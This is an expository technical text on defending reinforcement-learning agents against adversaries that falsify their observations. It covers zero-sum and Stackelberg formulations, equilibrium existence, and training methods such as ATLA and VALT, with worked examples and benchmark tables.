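Every two extra steps multiply the time by roughly 20 to 40, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. The ten-step game also needed 8.6 GB of memory. Exact solutions are therefore infeasible for the MuJoCo robots, whose runs last hundreds of steps and whose readings are continuous. Kaplowitz and colleagues point out that their conversion also works with approximate solvers, including neural networks trained by self-play, but the guarantee would then no longer hold.

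### Two games in which memory matters

To check the solver against a known answer, Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game. The agent first chooses A, which leads to state s₂ or s₃ with equal probability, or B, which leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. It then receives a reading and picks a final action, for these rewards:

| True state | Final action A | Final action B | Final action C |
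|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| s₂ | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| s₃ | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The adversary can always show the truth. It can also show s₁ as s₂, s₂ as s₃, or s₃ as s₁.

If both players have memory, the value is 0. After the first choice A, the adversary can show s₃ every time, and after B it can show s₂ every time. The agent then learns nothing from the readings, and its best final action is B, which earns 2 or −2 with equal probability. The agent can guarantee this average of 0 against any adversary by always finishing with B.

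A memoryless adversary must treat s₂ the same way after both first choices, although it would prefer to show s₃ after A and s₂ after B. Its best compromise is to show each state half of the time, and the agent's best reply then earns 0.25. The solver found the value of 0 to within about 10⁻⁸, much closer than its tolerance of 0.01 required.

The adversary's false readings can also reveal information. After the first choice A, the reading s₂ can only come from s₂, so showing it reveals the true state. *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Zheng, Jung and Lin, 2021) studies this leakage in a related security game. A defender who cannot see the state commits first, an informed attacker replies, and each sees the other's action at the end of the stage. With one stage, a Stackelberg equilibrium always exists and linear programming finds it.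 With several stages, the attacker has to give up some reward now to avoid revealing what it knows, and the paper proves that an approximate equilibrium exists over a finite number of stages.

The most realistic test in Kaplowitz and colleagues is Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The agent makes 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. With the game's default start, the agent could play an optimal fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen, so the adversary had no effect. This sequence works for the same reason as "move once, then stay" in the ring, because an agent with memory doesn't need observations in a deterministic environment with a known start.

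The game began in one of two situations with equal probability, so that the adversary would have some power. The two screens were similar enough for the adversary to make one look like the other. The permitted change was about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly.

| Setting | Agent's value in Freeway |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Adversary, both players with memory | 0.817 |
| Adversary, both players memoryless (approximate) | 0.759 |

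With memory, the agent recovers about 59 per cent of what a memoryless agent loses to the adversary. The solver took only 2.07 seconds because merging equivalent situations left 5,242 information sets, compared with 87,375 in the random eight-step games.

### Why a good defence is hard to compute

Even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, so the solver's exponential running time is not just a weakness of this algorithm. No known algorithm solves all problems of this kind in time polynomial in their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

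The proof, by McMahan and colleagues, uses an observation adversary with no choices at all. Take any partially observable MDP in which each state s produces a fixed observation o(s), and let the perturbation set contain only that observation:

B(s) = { o(s) }

The adversary has to show o(s), so the best defence is the best policy for the partially observable MDP. Approximating that policy was already known to be NP-hard, even among memoryless policies. The problem is therefore hard even without strategic behaviour by the adversary, because the agent must act without knowing the true state. This is a worst-case result, so particular problems can still be easy, such as the lava grid with its safe path between the exposed regions.

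If the adversary can attack actions but not observations, the agent sees the true state and the players take turns with nothing hidden. An optimal defence can then be computed backwards from the last step. With h for the current step and B(a) for the actions the adversary may substitute for a, the agent's value is

V_h(s) = max over a of min over a† in B(a) of [ r(s, a†) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a†) V_{h+1}(s′) ]

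The adversary replies after seeing the action the agent has picked, so neither player gains by randomising. The computation tries every action and every reply in each state, which takes polynomial time. McMahan and colleagues extend the method to attacks on the true state and on rewards. For games with a fixed number of steps, it works even if the adversary's reward is not the exact opposite of the agent's.

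The method fails for false observations because it picks the best action for each state separately. An agent that sees only a reading must choose the same action, or the same mixture of actions, for all the true states that could have produced it. A choice that is better for one of those states may be worse for another, as on the ring.

### When the order of play matters

Whether maximin equals minimax depends on which policies the players may use. If the agent in the road game may not randomise and must commit first, it can guarantee only 0, because the adversary blocks whichever road it takes. If the adversary must instead commit first to blocking one road, it blocks the fast one and the agent earns 1. Neither number equals the value of 3/4, even though the rewards are exactly opposed. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) has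 a similar two-by-two example, in which the payoff is 0 or −a depending on who leads, and −a/(1 + a) if both players randomise.

A game whose players have no memory may have no Nash equilibrium, even if they can randomise at each step. The two-step game of Kaplowitz and colleagues is an example. The figure of 0.25 for memoryless players is what the agent earns if the adversary fixes its rule first. In that solution, the agent plays A first, then A, B or C when it reads s₁, s₂ or s₃ respectively. An adversary that knows this policy can show s₂ as s₃ and s₃ as s₁, which lowers the agent's average to −1.5. If the memoryless agent commits first, the most it can guarantee is 0, by always finishing with B. The maximin value of 0 is therefore below the minimax value of 0.25, so the memoryless game has no Nash equilibrium. Kuhn's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires players that forget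 nothing.

Kaplowitz and colleagues describe the agent as strictly worse off in the zero-sum game when both players have memory, and say that in general memory could help either side. Both statements hold if the adversary commits first. But if the agent commits first, giving both players memory can never lower the agent's guarantee. An adversary facing a memoryless agent gains nothing from memory, because its problem is an ordinary MDP, and an agent that has memory can choose not to use it.

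The minimax theorem relies on being able to mix any two policies, but averaging the weights of two neural network policies does not produce a mixture of their behaviour. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) explains that the order of play is irrelevant if the payoff is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's, but can matter otherwise. Suppose the agent picks a number x, the adversary picks y, and the agent receives sin(x + y). Whoever moves second decides the outcome, so the agent gets −1 if it moves first and 1 if it moves second. Even when no Nash equilibrium exists, the player who moves first still has a best policy under mild conditions, but finding it is NP-hard in general.

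*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the max-min and min-max returns are equal for tabular policies and one class of neural networks when the adversary alters the reward. The proof uses the fact that any two policies achieving at least a given return are connected by a continuous path of policies that also achieve it. It also requires the agent's return to be convex in the adversary's choice, which is true for altered rewards because the return is a weighted sum of them. A false observation can change the agent's action and therefore the states that follow, so the return is not convex in general and the proof does not apply.

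When the two orders give different answers, the maximin is the relevant one for an agent deployed with fixed weights. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that robust training is inherently sequential, although most earlier work modeled it as a simultaneous game. Venkatesh and colleagues likewise assume that the real attacker appears only at test time, and their strongest attacks use the agent's learned value function.

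Randomising over whole networks restores the equality between the maximin and minimax values. If each side has a finite pool of trained policies and draws one at the start of every run, the average returns form an ordinary payoff table, and the minimax theorem applies to it. The guarantee covers only the adversaries in the pool, so a newly trained one may do more harm.

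## Equilibria when the adversary has its own reward

An adversary that is penalized for each reading it alters, or rewarded only for collisions, will sometimes leave the agent's observations unchanged even when it could do harm by altering them. A designer who knows this can let the agent take risks that the zero-sum model rules out. The gain can be large, but it depends on the designer being right about the adversary's reward.

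### Committing first

Let V₁ be the agent's return, V₂ the adversary's, and BR(π) the set of the adversary's best responses once the agent has committed to π. McMahan and colleagues define the defence problem as

max over π of min over ν in BR(π) of V₁(π, ν)

This is the weak Stackelberg problem, in which the adversary breaks ties against the agent. Replacing the inner minimum with a maximum gives the strong version.

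How the adversary breaks ties between its best responses doesn't affect the agent's reward when their rewards are opposed, but it can affect it a great deal otherwise. In the general-sum road game, the adversary is rewarded only for stopping the agent on the fast road, so it is indifferent between its actions if the agent always takes the slow road. The agent then gets 1 if the adversary breaks the tie in the agent's favor and 0 if it doesn't.

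The agent can remove the tie by taking the fast road one time in a hundred. Blocking the fast road is then the adversary's only best response, and the agent averages 0.99. Taking the fast road one time in a thousand would give 0.999, but never taking it brings the tie back. With ties broken against it, the agent can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. This is why *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) defines the pessimistic value as a least upper bound and the optimistic value as a maximum. It cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir that the two values are equal in almost every finite game, meaning with probability 1 if the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

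Sequential tasks don't have payoffs of that sort. Two adversary policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches always tie, even if the rewards change slightly. The choice between the weak and strong versions therefore matters for observation games, and the weak version is the cautious one.

### The guarantee that survives

Let π* be a maximin policy and v the return it guarantees. For any adversary policy ν that stays within B(s),

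V₁(π*, ν) ≥ min over ν′ of V₁(π*, ν′) = v

The adversary's reward appears nowhere in this line, so the guarantee holds whatever the adversary wants. Also, BR(π) is only a part of the set of permitted adversary policies, so for every π

min over ν in BR(π) of V₁(π, ν) ≥ min over all ν of V₁(π, ν)

Maximizing each side over π shows that the value of committing against a known adversary is at least v. Knowing the adversary's aim can therefore raise the agent's expected return and never lowers it.

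Both lines of work take B(s) as given. If a real attacker can alter a sensor that was assumed to be safe, or alter any sensor by more than B(s) allows, the agent may earn less than v. A designer who adopts the maximin policy doesn't have to guess the attacker's motives, but still has to guess which sensors it can alter and by how much.

### A price for misleading the agent

Suppose an agent can either drive fast, relying on a reading the adversary can alter, or drive cautiously and ignore it. Driving fast returns 10 if the reading is true and 0 if it is false. Driving cautiously returns 6 either way. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's return, minus a penalty c whenever it falsifies the reading. Each cell gives the agent's return, then the adversary's.

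| | Adversary misleads | Adversary leaves the reading alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drives fast | 0, −c | 10, −10 |
| Agent drives cautiously | 6, −6 − c | 6, −6 |

If the agent drives fast with probability p, misleading it lowers its average return by 10p and incurs a penalty of c for the adversary. The adversary therefore misleads the agent when p is above c/10, leaves the reading unchanged when p is below c/10, and is indifferent when p equals c/10.

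When the adversary's penalty for altering an observation is 0, the game is zero-sum. The adversary misleads the agent if there is any chance that the agent drives fast, so the agent does best by always driving cautiously, and the value of the game is 6.

When the adversary's penalty for misleading the agent is 8, both players randomise in the only Nash equilibrium. The agent drives fast with probability 0.8, which makes the adversary indifferent. The adversary misleads with probability 0.4, which makes driving fast worth 10 × 0.6 = 6, the same as driving cautiously. The penalty changes how the agent drives, but the agent's return is still 6.

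The agent can earn more than its Nash equilibrium return of 6 by committing to a policy. If it commits to driving fast with a probability just under 0.8, the adversary's only best response is to leave the reading alone, and the agent earns almost 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The adversary is no worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, where it receives −9.2 because the agent's return of 6 and its own average spending of 3.2 both count against it. The agent's gain is almost equal to the amount the adversary would have spent on attacks.

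If the attacker turns out to face no penalty for misleading the agent, it does so every time. The agent then receives reward only on its cautious runs, so its average reward is about 1.2.

| Price c | Agent's Nash return | Best commitment: probability of driving fast | Return if the attacker pays c | Return if the attacker pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | just under 0.4 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
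| 8 | 6 | just under 0.8 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

When the attacker's penalty for misleading the agent is 12, it exceeds the most reward the agent can lose by being misled. The agent therefore always drives fast and earns 10, both in the Nash equilibrium and when it commits to a policy. The same policy earns 0 against an attacker that faces no penalty.

Between attack penalties of 0 and 10, each extra unit of penalty adds 0.4 to the committed return and subtracts 0.6 from the guaranteed return. Suppose the designer believes that the attacker's penalty is 8, but allows a probability w that it is zero. An agent that drives fast with a probability p below 0.8 then has an average return of 6 + p(4 − 10w). Driving fast some of the time therefore raises the average return if w is below 0.4. If w is above 0.4, the agent should always drive cautiously, as in the zero-sum solution.

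McMahan and colleagues warn that an attacker could lie about its method to bait the agent into a policy that suits the attacker. In the example here, an attacker that incurs no penalty but passes for one that incurs a penalty of 8 cuts the agent's return from 6 to 1.2. When the rewards are opposed, McMahan and colleagues' defence achieves at least the game's value regardless of the attack. They state this guarantee without restriction, but for other rewards it covers only attackers that actually maximise the reward in the model.

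### Why good commitments sit next to bad ones

At a probability of exactly 0.8, the adversary is indifferent, and the agent earns 9.2 or 1.2 depending on which response the adversary chooses. Bulinski and colleagues call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single best commitment, which is either a pure strategy or an unstable mixed strategy.

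The proof divides the leader's possible mixtures into regions, one for each of the follower's replies. Within a region the leader's payoff is linear, so its maximum lies at a corner. A corner that mixes two or more actions lies on the border between two regions, where the follower is indifferent between two replies. In a general-sum game the leader's payoffs under those two replies would be equal only by coincidence, but in a zero-sum game they must be equal, so every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable.

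Setting p slightly below the border breaks the tie but leaves the agent exposed to small mistakes by the adversary. At p = 0.79, an adversary that misleads the agent when it shouldn't loses only 0.1, while the agent loses 7.9. A sensible designer would leave a wider margin, such as p = 0.7, where the agent earns 8.8 instead of 9.2 and deters every adversary whose penalty for misleading it is above 7.

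Inspection problems have the same structure. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to an inspection probability chooses the same probability as in the Nash equilibrium. The inspector still earns more, because the other party chooses the response the inspector prefers instead of randomising.

### General-sum games that are zero-sum in disguise

The Nash return in the price example stays at 6 until the price reaches 10, as though the adversary's costs were irrelevant. The reason is that the game has the same Nash equilibria as a certain zero-sum game. Suppose the adversary's return has the form

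V₂(π, ν) = −k V₁(π, ν) − C(ν)

where k is a positive number and C(ν) is a cost that depends only on the adversary's own policy. Now replace the agent's return V₁ with V₁ + C(ν)/k. Against any fixed adversary the added term is a constant, so the agent ranks its policies exactly as before. The adversary's return is now −k times the agent's, so the new game is zero-sum apart from the scale. Neither player's best responses have changed, and therefore neither have the Nash equilibria.

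When the adversary's penalty for misleading the agent is 8, the agent's payoffs in this zero-sum version are 8 for driving fast and 14 for driving cautiously if it is misled, and 10 and 6 if it is not. The game's value is 9.2, and the agent's equilibrium policy is to drive fast with probability 0.8. Subtracting the adversary's average penalty of 3.2 gives the agent's true return of 6. Equilibrium policies are interchangeable, as in any zero-sum game, but the agent's true return can differ between equilibria if the adversary's average penalty does.

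The equivalence doesn't extend to commitment when the adversary's reward includes a cost term. An agent that commits compares policies that lead to different adversary replies, so C(ν) varies between them and the Stackelberg solution changes. If the adversary's reward is only a rescaled version of −V₁, the adversary still minimises the agent's return and the Stackelberg solution stays the same.

Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, study several classes of games that generalise zero-sum games. In some of them, including games with the same best responses as a zero-sum game, the leader can get only its maximin value in every Nash equilibrium but more by committing to a strategy. They consider the Nash equilibrium a questionable solution for such games. They also identify a class where maximin, Nash and committed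 returns all coincide. In that class, when one player gains by changing strategy alone, the other never gains, and when the change leaves one player's payoff the same, it leaves the other's the same too. The price example is outside this class because both players can gain from one player's change. If the agent drives fast half the time and the price of misleading it is 8, the adversary gains 3 by no longer misleading it, and the agent gains 5.

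Regret is also a disguised zero-sum objective. An adversary that maximises regret receives V*(ν) − V₁(π, ν), where V*(ν) is the best return any agent could get against ν. Since V*(ν) depends only on the adversary's policy, it acts as a negative cost. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* uses a more general objective,

α × (−V₁(π, ν)) + (1 − α) × V*(ν)

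with α between 0 and 1, where α = 0.5 corresponds to regret. For every α above 0 the game has the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game. The general-sum formulation therefore makes a difference mainly because the paper has the agent commit first. Its experiments alter the dynamics and delay the actions, but the algebra is the same for false readings.

In the driving example, the best attainable return is 6 when the adversary misleads and 10 when it does not. If the adversary compares these two returns, it gives up 4 by misleading, so it behaves exactly like an adversary that receives a penalty of 4 for doing so. The corresponding row of the table shows that an agent relying on this assumption gets a return of 7.6 if it is right and 3.6 if the adversary only wants to do harm.

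### When the cost depends on where the agent goes

If the adversary is penalized for each altered observation, its total penalty usually depends on both policies, because the agent helps determine which states the run visits and how long it lasts. For example, if a Hopper robot falls early, the adversary is penalized for fewer observations. Moving such a penalty into the agent's return would change how the agent ranks its own policies, so the argument above no longer holds.

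Suppose the adversary can alter the reading only on the fast route, and pays only if the agent goes there. The cell in which the agent drives cautiously and the adversary would have misled it changes from (6, −6 − c) to (6, −6). At a price of 12 there are now two sorts of Nash equilibrium:

- The agent drives fast and the adversary leaves the reading alone. The agent earns 10.
- The agent drives cautiously and the adversary's policy is to mislead it on the fast route. The agent earns 6. It will not switch to driving fast, which would earn 0, and the adversary has no reason to change a policy that it never has to pay for.

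The equilibria have different values, and their policies are not interchangeable. An agent that follows its policy from the first equilibrium against the adversary from the second earns 0. No zero-sum game has equilibria like these, so the effect of the adversary's own reward cannot be removed by restating the rewards in zero-sum form. Advice to play a Nash policy is also incomplete, because the agent needs to know which equilibrium the adversary is playing.

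The agent benefits from committing to drive fast. The adversary would then have to give up 12 to take only 10 from the agent, so its threat to mislead the agent is not credible and the agent earns 10.

When the penalty for misleading is 8, the same change in when it applies hurts the agent. The adversary now incurs the penalty and gets the benefit of misleading only on fast runs, so it gains by misleading any agent that drives fast with positive probability. The agent's best commitment is to drive cautiously, which returns 6, compared with 9.2 under the flat penalty. A designer who wants to exploit the penalties an attacker faces therefore has to know how they arise as well as how large they are.

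### Commitment compared with Nash equilibrium

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* adapts a proposition from Başar and Olsder's textbook on dynamic games. In a sufficiently smooth general-sum game, if the adversary has exactly one best response to each agent policy, the agent's Stackelberg return is at least as high as its return in any Nash equilibrium. This is because the agent can commit to its policy from any Nash equilibrium. The adversary's only best response is then its own policy from that equilibrium, so the agent earns its Nash return. The Stackelberg return comes from the agent's best commitment, so it can't be lower.

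The condition of a unique best response fails in every finite game where the agent can randomise and the adversary's best response depends on the agent's policy. The agent's mixed policies form a connected set, so the regions where different responses are best must meet, and where they meet the adversary has more than one best response.

Without it, the conclusion can also fail. If the adversary's reward is the same whatever happens, every reply is a best response. In the driving example, "drive fast, leave the reading alone" is then a Nash equilibrium worth 10 to the agent, and "drive cautiously, mislead" is another worth 6. With ties broken against the agent, the best commitment is worth only 6.

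Leonardos and Melolidakis give the corresponding result for finite games. A game is non-degenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of pure strategies it mixes. In such games

maximin value ≤ every Nash return ≤ committed value

Ties between the follower's best replies don't hurt the leader here, because the leader can give up a tiny amount of return to make the reply it prefers the follower's only best one, as the agent does by staying just under 0.8. In degenerate games where the follower breaks ties against the leader, von Stengel and Zamir's results guarantee only that the leader's return from committing is at least its lowest Nash return.

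Leonardos and Melolidakis also show that if a pure strategy is the best commitment in a non-degenerate game, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. In such games, a leader can therefore do better than every Nash equilibrium only by committing to a mixed strategy. In the price example, the best commitment at 12 is pure and gains nothing, while at 8 it is mixed and gains 3.2. This matters for deep reinforcement learning because designers often remove the randomness from a trained policy before using it, which would destroy a mixed commitment.

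A good commitment can even include an action that would be a mistake in a simultaneous game. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose a leader chooses up or down and a follower chooses left or right. Up gives the leader 1 more than down whatever the follower does, so the only Nash equilibrium is up and left, and the leader earns 1. If the leader commits to down, the follower plays right and the leader earns 2. If the leader instead commits to playing up with probability just under one half, the follower still plays right and the leader earns almost 2.5. Any such commitment problem can be rewritten as finding an ordinary equilibrium of a larger game in which the leader moves first, but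 Conitzer argues that Stackelberg mixed strategies still deserve separate study.

Solutions are also harder to compute. Linear programming solves a finite zero-sum game given as a payoff table. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) points out that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for general-sum tables. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. McMahan and colleagues say that no general method is known for finding weak Stackelberg equilibria of the attack-and-defence game. The case they solve efficiently for arbitrary adversary rewards excludes false observations. Designers who give an observation adversary its own reward therefore have no general algorithm for computing exact solutions, so they train neural networks instead.

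### Several agents, each with its own adversary

With more than one agent, the difficulties of general-sum games arise even if every adversary is exactly opposed to its target. He et al. pair each of N agents with an adversary that alters only that agent's observations and receives the negative of that agent's reward. The 2N rewards sum to zero, but the minimax theorem covers only two-player games. The agents may be partners or rivals, and an adversary that misleads one agent may help another.

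He and colleagues therefore look for a robust equilibrium, in which no agent and no adversary can gain by deviating alone, whatever the starting state. They argue that a maximin solution suits a single agent or a team with one common reward, but not agents with separate interests. Their existence theorem requires:

- finitely many states and actions
- bounded rewards
- rewards and transition probabilities that don't change over time
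- a one-to-one relation, in each state, between an adversary's actions and the readings they produce
- one reward function shared by all the agents

The last condition excludes the case that motivated the choice of equilibrium. He et al. need it because their proof turns the problem into a two-player zero-sum game, with one player representing all the agents and the other all the adversaries. They extend the theorem to policies that use a fixed number of recent observations, and allow different adversaries to have different powers.

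The one-to-one condition is harder to interpret. According to He and colleagues, it means that a deterministic adversary only shuffles the names of the states. If the shuffle is fixed, the agents can learn to undo it. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* proves that the problem is then an ordinary Markov game, for which equilibria exist. But the condition as stated applies to each state separately, so it also allows an adversary to show the same reading in every state.

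The three-state ring of Zhang and colleagues meets all five conditions, with a single agent and an adversary that simply names the reading to show. Suppose it had a robust equilibrium (π*, ν*). For every starting state and every other policy π,

min over ν of V(π, ν) ≤ V(π, ν*) ≤ V(π*, ν*) = min over ν of V(π*, ν)

So π* would have the best worst-case return from every starting state, but Zhang and colleagues proved that the ring has no such policy. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every game that meets its stated conditions. The error is in its Bellman equation, which solves a separate maximin problem in each true state and so lets the agent behave differently in states it cannot tell apart. On the ring, that equation gives a value of 100 everywhere, which the agent could earn only if it knew its true state.

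*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* identifies the same conflict. It proves that an equilibrium exists for each state taken alone, but that one which holds for all states at once need not exist, because the agents may have to trade one state off against another. As an example of such trade-offs, it describes a game with two agents, two actions and two states. In state 1 the agents earn 1 if their actions match, and in state 2 they earn 1 if their actions differ. Matching actions move the game to the other state, and differing actions leave it where it is. Each agent has an adversary that can show it either state. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case returns are:

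| Joint policy of the two agents | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match in one state, differ in the other | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each flips a coin | 50 | 50 |

No joint policy is best from both states. The game also has two equilibrium values when it starts in state 2, even though the agents share the same reward and each adversary's reward is the exact opposite. Always choosing different actions is an equilibrium worth 100, since the agents cannot earn more and the adversaries cannot influence agents that ignore their observations. Flipping coins is also an equilibrium, but it is worth only 50. If one agent flips a coin, the actions match half the time whatever the other does, so neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone.

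The paper's remedy is to fix the probability of each starting state and maximise the average worst-case return, which treats the team as a single committed player. It proves that some policy achieves this maximum whenever there are finitely many states and actions. If the game starts in state 2, "always differ" is optimal under this criterion. If both starts are equally likely, the last three policies in the table tie with an average of 50.

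To approximate this solution, the researchers trained a policy network and an adversary network for each agent, with the adversaries minimising the shared return. In a simulated task where three agents must spread out to cover landmarks, three standard methods averaged between −382 and −391 (higher is better) with clean observations. When the same methods were trained and tested with adversaries saved from the new algorithm's training, their averages fell to between −516 and −572. Agents from the new algorithm averaged −401 against those adversaries. However, the researchers did not train a fresh adversary against each finished team, so the worst-case scores may be lower for all the methods.

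## Training against an adversary that minimises the agent's return

Exact solvers cannot handle tasks as large as MuJoCo robot control, so researchers train two neural networks, the agent and the adversary, against each other and then measure how well the agent performs under new attacks.

### Taking turns

Zhang and colleagues published the standard recipe in 2021 under the name alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It needs a simulator, the perturbation sets B(s), and a policy network and a value network for each player. Every iteration has two halves:

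1. The adversary's weights stay fixed while the agent runs in the simulator. The program stores each reading the agent saw, its action, its reward and the next reading, and PPO updates the agent from these records.
2. The agent's weights stay fixed while the adversary runs against it. In each true state s the adversary's network outputs a vector Δ, and the program clips s + Δ so that the result lies in B(s). It stores s, Δ, the next true state and the negative of the agent's reward, and PPO updates the adversary.

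Zhang and colleagues alternated one update of the agent with one update of the adversary and did not tune that ratio. The true state is available in the simulator during training, but giving it to the agent's policy and advantage estimate made the results worse.

Memory can help an agent cope with false readings, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which passes a learned summary of past inputs from one step to the next. They trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps.

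Agents learn more slowly under attack. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the alternating agents trained for 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, and sometimes needed a larger exploration bonus. Results vary a lot between runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setup and reported the one with median robustness.

### Penalising sensitivity instead

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had proposed a defence that needs no learned adversary. It penalises D, the distance between action distributions in their bound on the lost return. This distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so they replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which limits it:

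D ≤ √(KL / 2)

For a robot with one joint, PPO's policy draws the action from a normal distribution whose mean μ(s) comes from the network and whose standard deviation σ is the same in every state. Then

KL = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / (2σ²)

If σ is 0.5 and the worst permitted reading shifts the mean by 0.1, the divergence is 0.02 and D is at most 0.1. Training estimates the largest divergence over the readings in B(s), either by gradient search or by computing a guaranteed limit on how far the network's output can move, and adds it to the loss with a weight κ.

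This method does not use the adversary's reward, so it is neither zero-sum nor general-sum. The penalty also does not depend on the consequences of a change in action, so a change that does not reduce the return is penalised as much as an equally large one that makes the robot fall.

The table compares the two approaches at the radii ε used in the 2021 paper. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest average return under six kinds of attack, including 100 to 200 separately trained adversaries per agent.

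| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| PPO with penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
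| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory helps only when the agent also trains against an adversary. Without memory, alternating training earns lower returns under attack than the penalty does on all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that it does better on Hopper and Walker2d, but the returns they report show the opposite. Alternating training with memory earns the highest returns on every task, by a wide margin on HalfCheetah and Ant but only barely on Walker2d.

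The penalty smooths a network that is too sensitive to tiny changes, while the adversary exposes plans that would fail even with a perfectly smooth network, such as a route that passes close to a trap. More smoothing therefore cannot replace training against the adversary. On Hopper, raising κ to 1 cut the clean return to 1,436, and no value of κ matched the alternating agents' return under attack.

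### Learning from stored experience

Both methods now serve mainly as baselines, though newer methods still use the penalty. PPO discards its data after each update, and in alternating training the adversary needs its own simulator runs. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) store old steps in a buffer and reuse them, so they need far fewer runs. An adversary cannot easily reuse its old steps, because they record how an earlier version of the agent reacted.

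Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, get round this by exploiting the opposed rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's expected return after action a in true state s, with the adversary active from then on. The adversary's expected return from showing s̃ in state s is then

−Σₐ π(a | s̃) Q(s, a)

An adversary that minimises the agent's return can use the Q-function that the agent has to learn anyway, so it needs no separate value function or simulator runs. An adversary with a reward decoupled from the agent's would need a second value estimate.

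In one version of the method, known as virtual alternative training (VALT), the adversary picks each reading in B(s) with a probability proportional to exp(−V(s, s̃)/α), where V(s, s̃) is essentially the sum above without its minus sign. If B(s) contains two readings, with V values of 10 and 8, the adversary shows the worse one 88 per cent of the time at α = 1 and 55 per cent of the time at α = 10. The other version mixes the worst reading, found by gradient search, with uniformly random ones.

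The next table gives the lowest average return across the attacks that Nakanishi and colleagues ran. Most of the ATLA and VALT agents also used the smoothness penalty.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Simulator steps (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalty | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 | 5–10 |
| ATLA | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 | 10–20 |
| SAC, no defence | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 | 0.5–3 |
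| SAC with penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 | 0.5–3 |
| SAC agent alternating with PPO adversary | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 | 5.5–13 |
| VALT, worst reading | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 | 0.5–3 |
| VALT, soft | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 | 0.5–3 |

VALT clearly outperforms ATLA on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with a fraction of the simulator steps. However, penalised SAC does best on Walker2d and penalised PPO does best on Ant. On Hopper, SAC with no defence beats every PPO agent in the table, so some of the apparent progress in adversarial training on that task came from making up for a weaker learning algorithm.

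The fifth row tests alternating training most directly, and its results are disappointing on three of the four tasks. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the two learners are hard to balance around a sharp equilibrium, and that the softened adversary makes the equilibrium smoother.

### Circling an equilibrium

A game with two numbers shows the difficulty. The agent adjusts θ, the adversary adjusts ψ, and the agent's return is f = θψ. The agent wants f to be large and the adversary wants it to be small, and the only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. If both take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, then

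θ′ = θ + 0.1ψ

ψ′ = ψ − 0.1θ

When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

θ′² + ψ′² = 1.01 (θ² + ψ²)

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. The players spiral outwards, and after 1,000 steps they are 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. If the adversary responds to θ′ instead of θ, as in alternating training, the players stop spiralling outwards but circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer.

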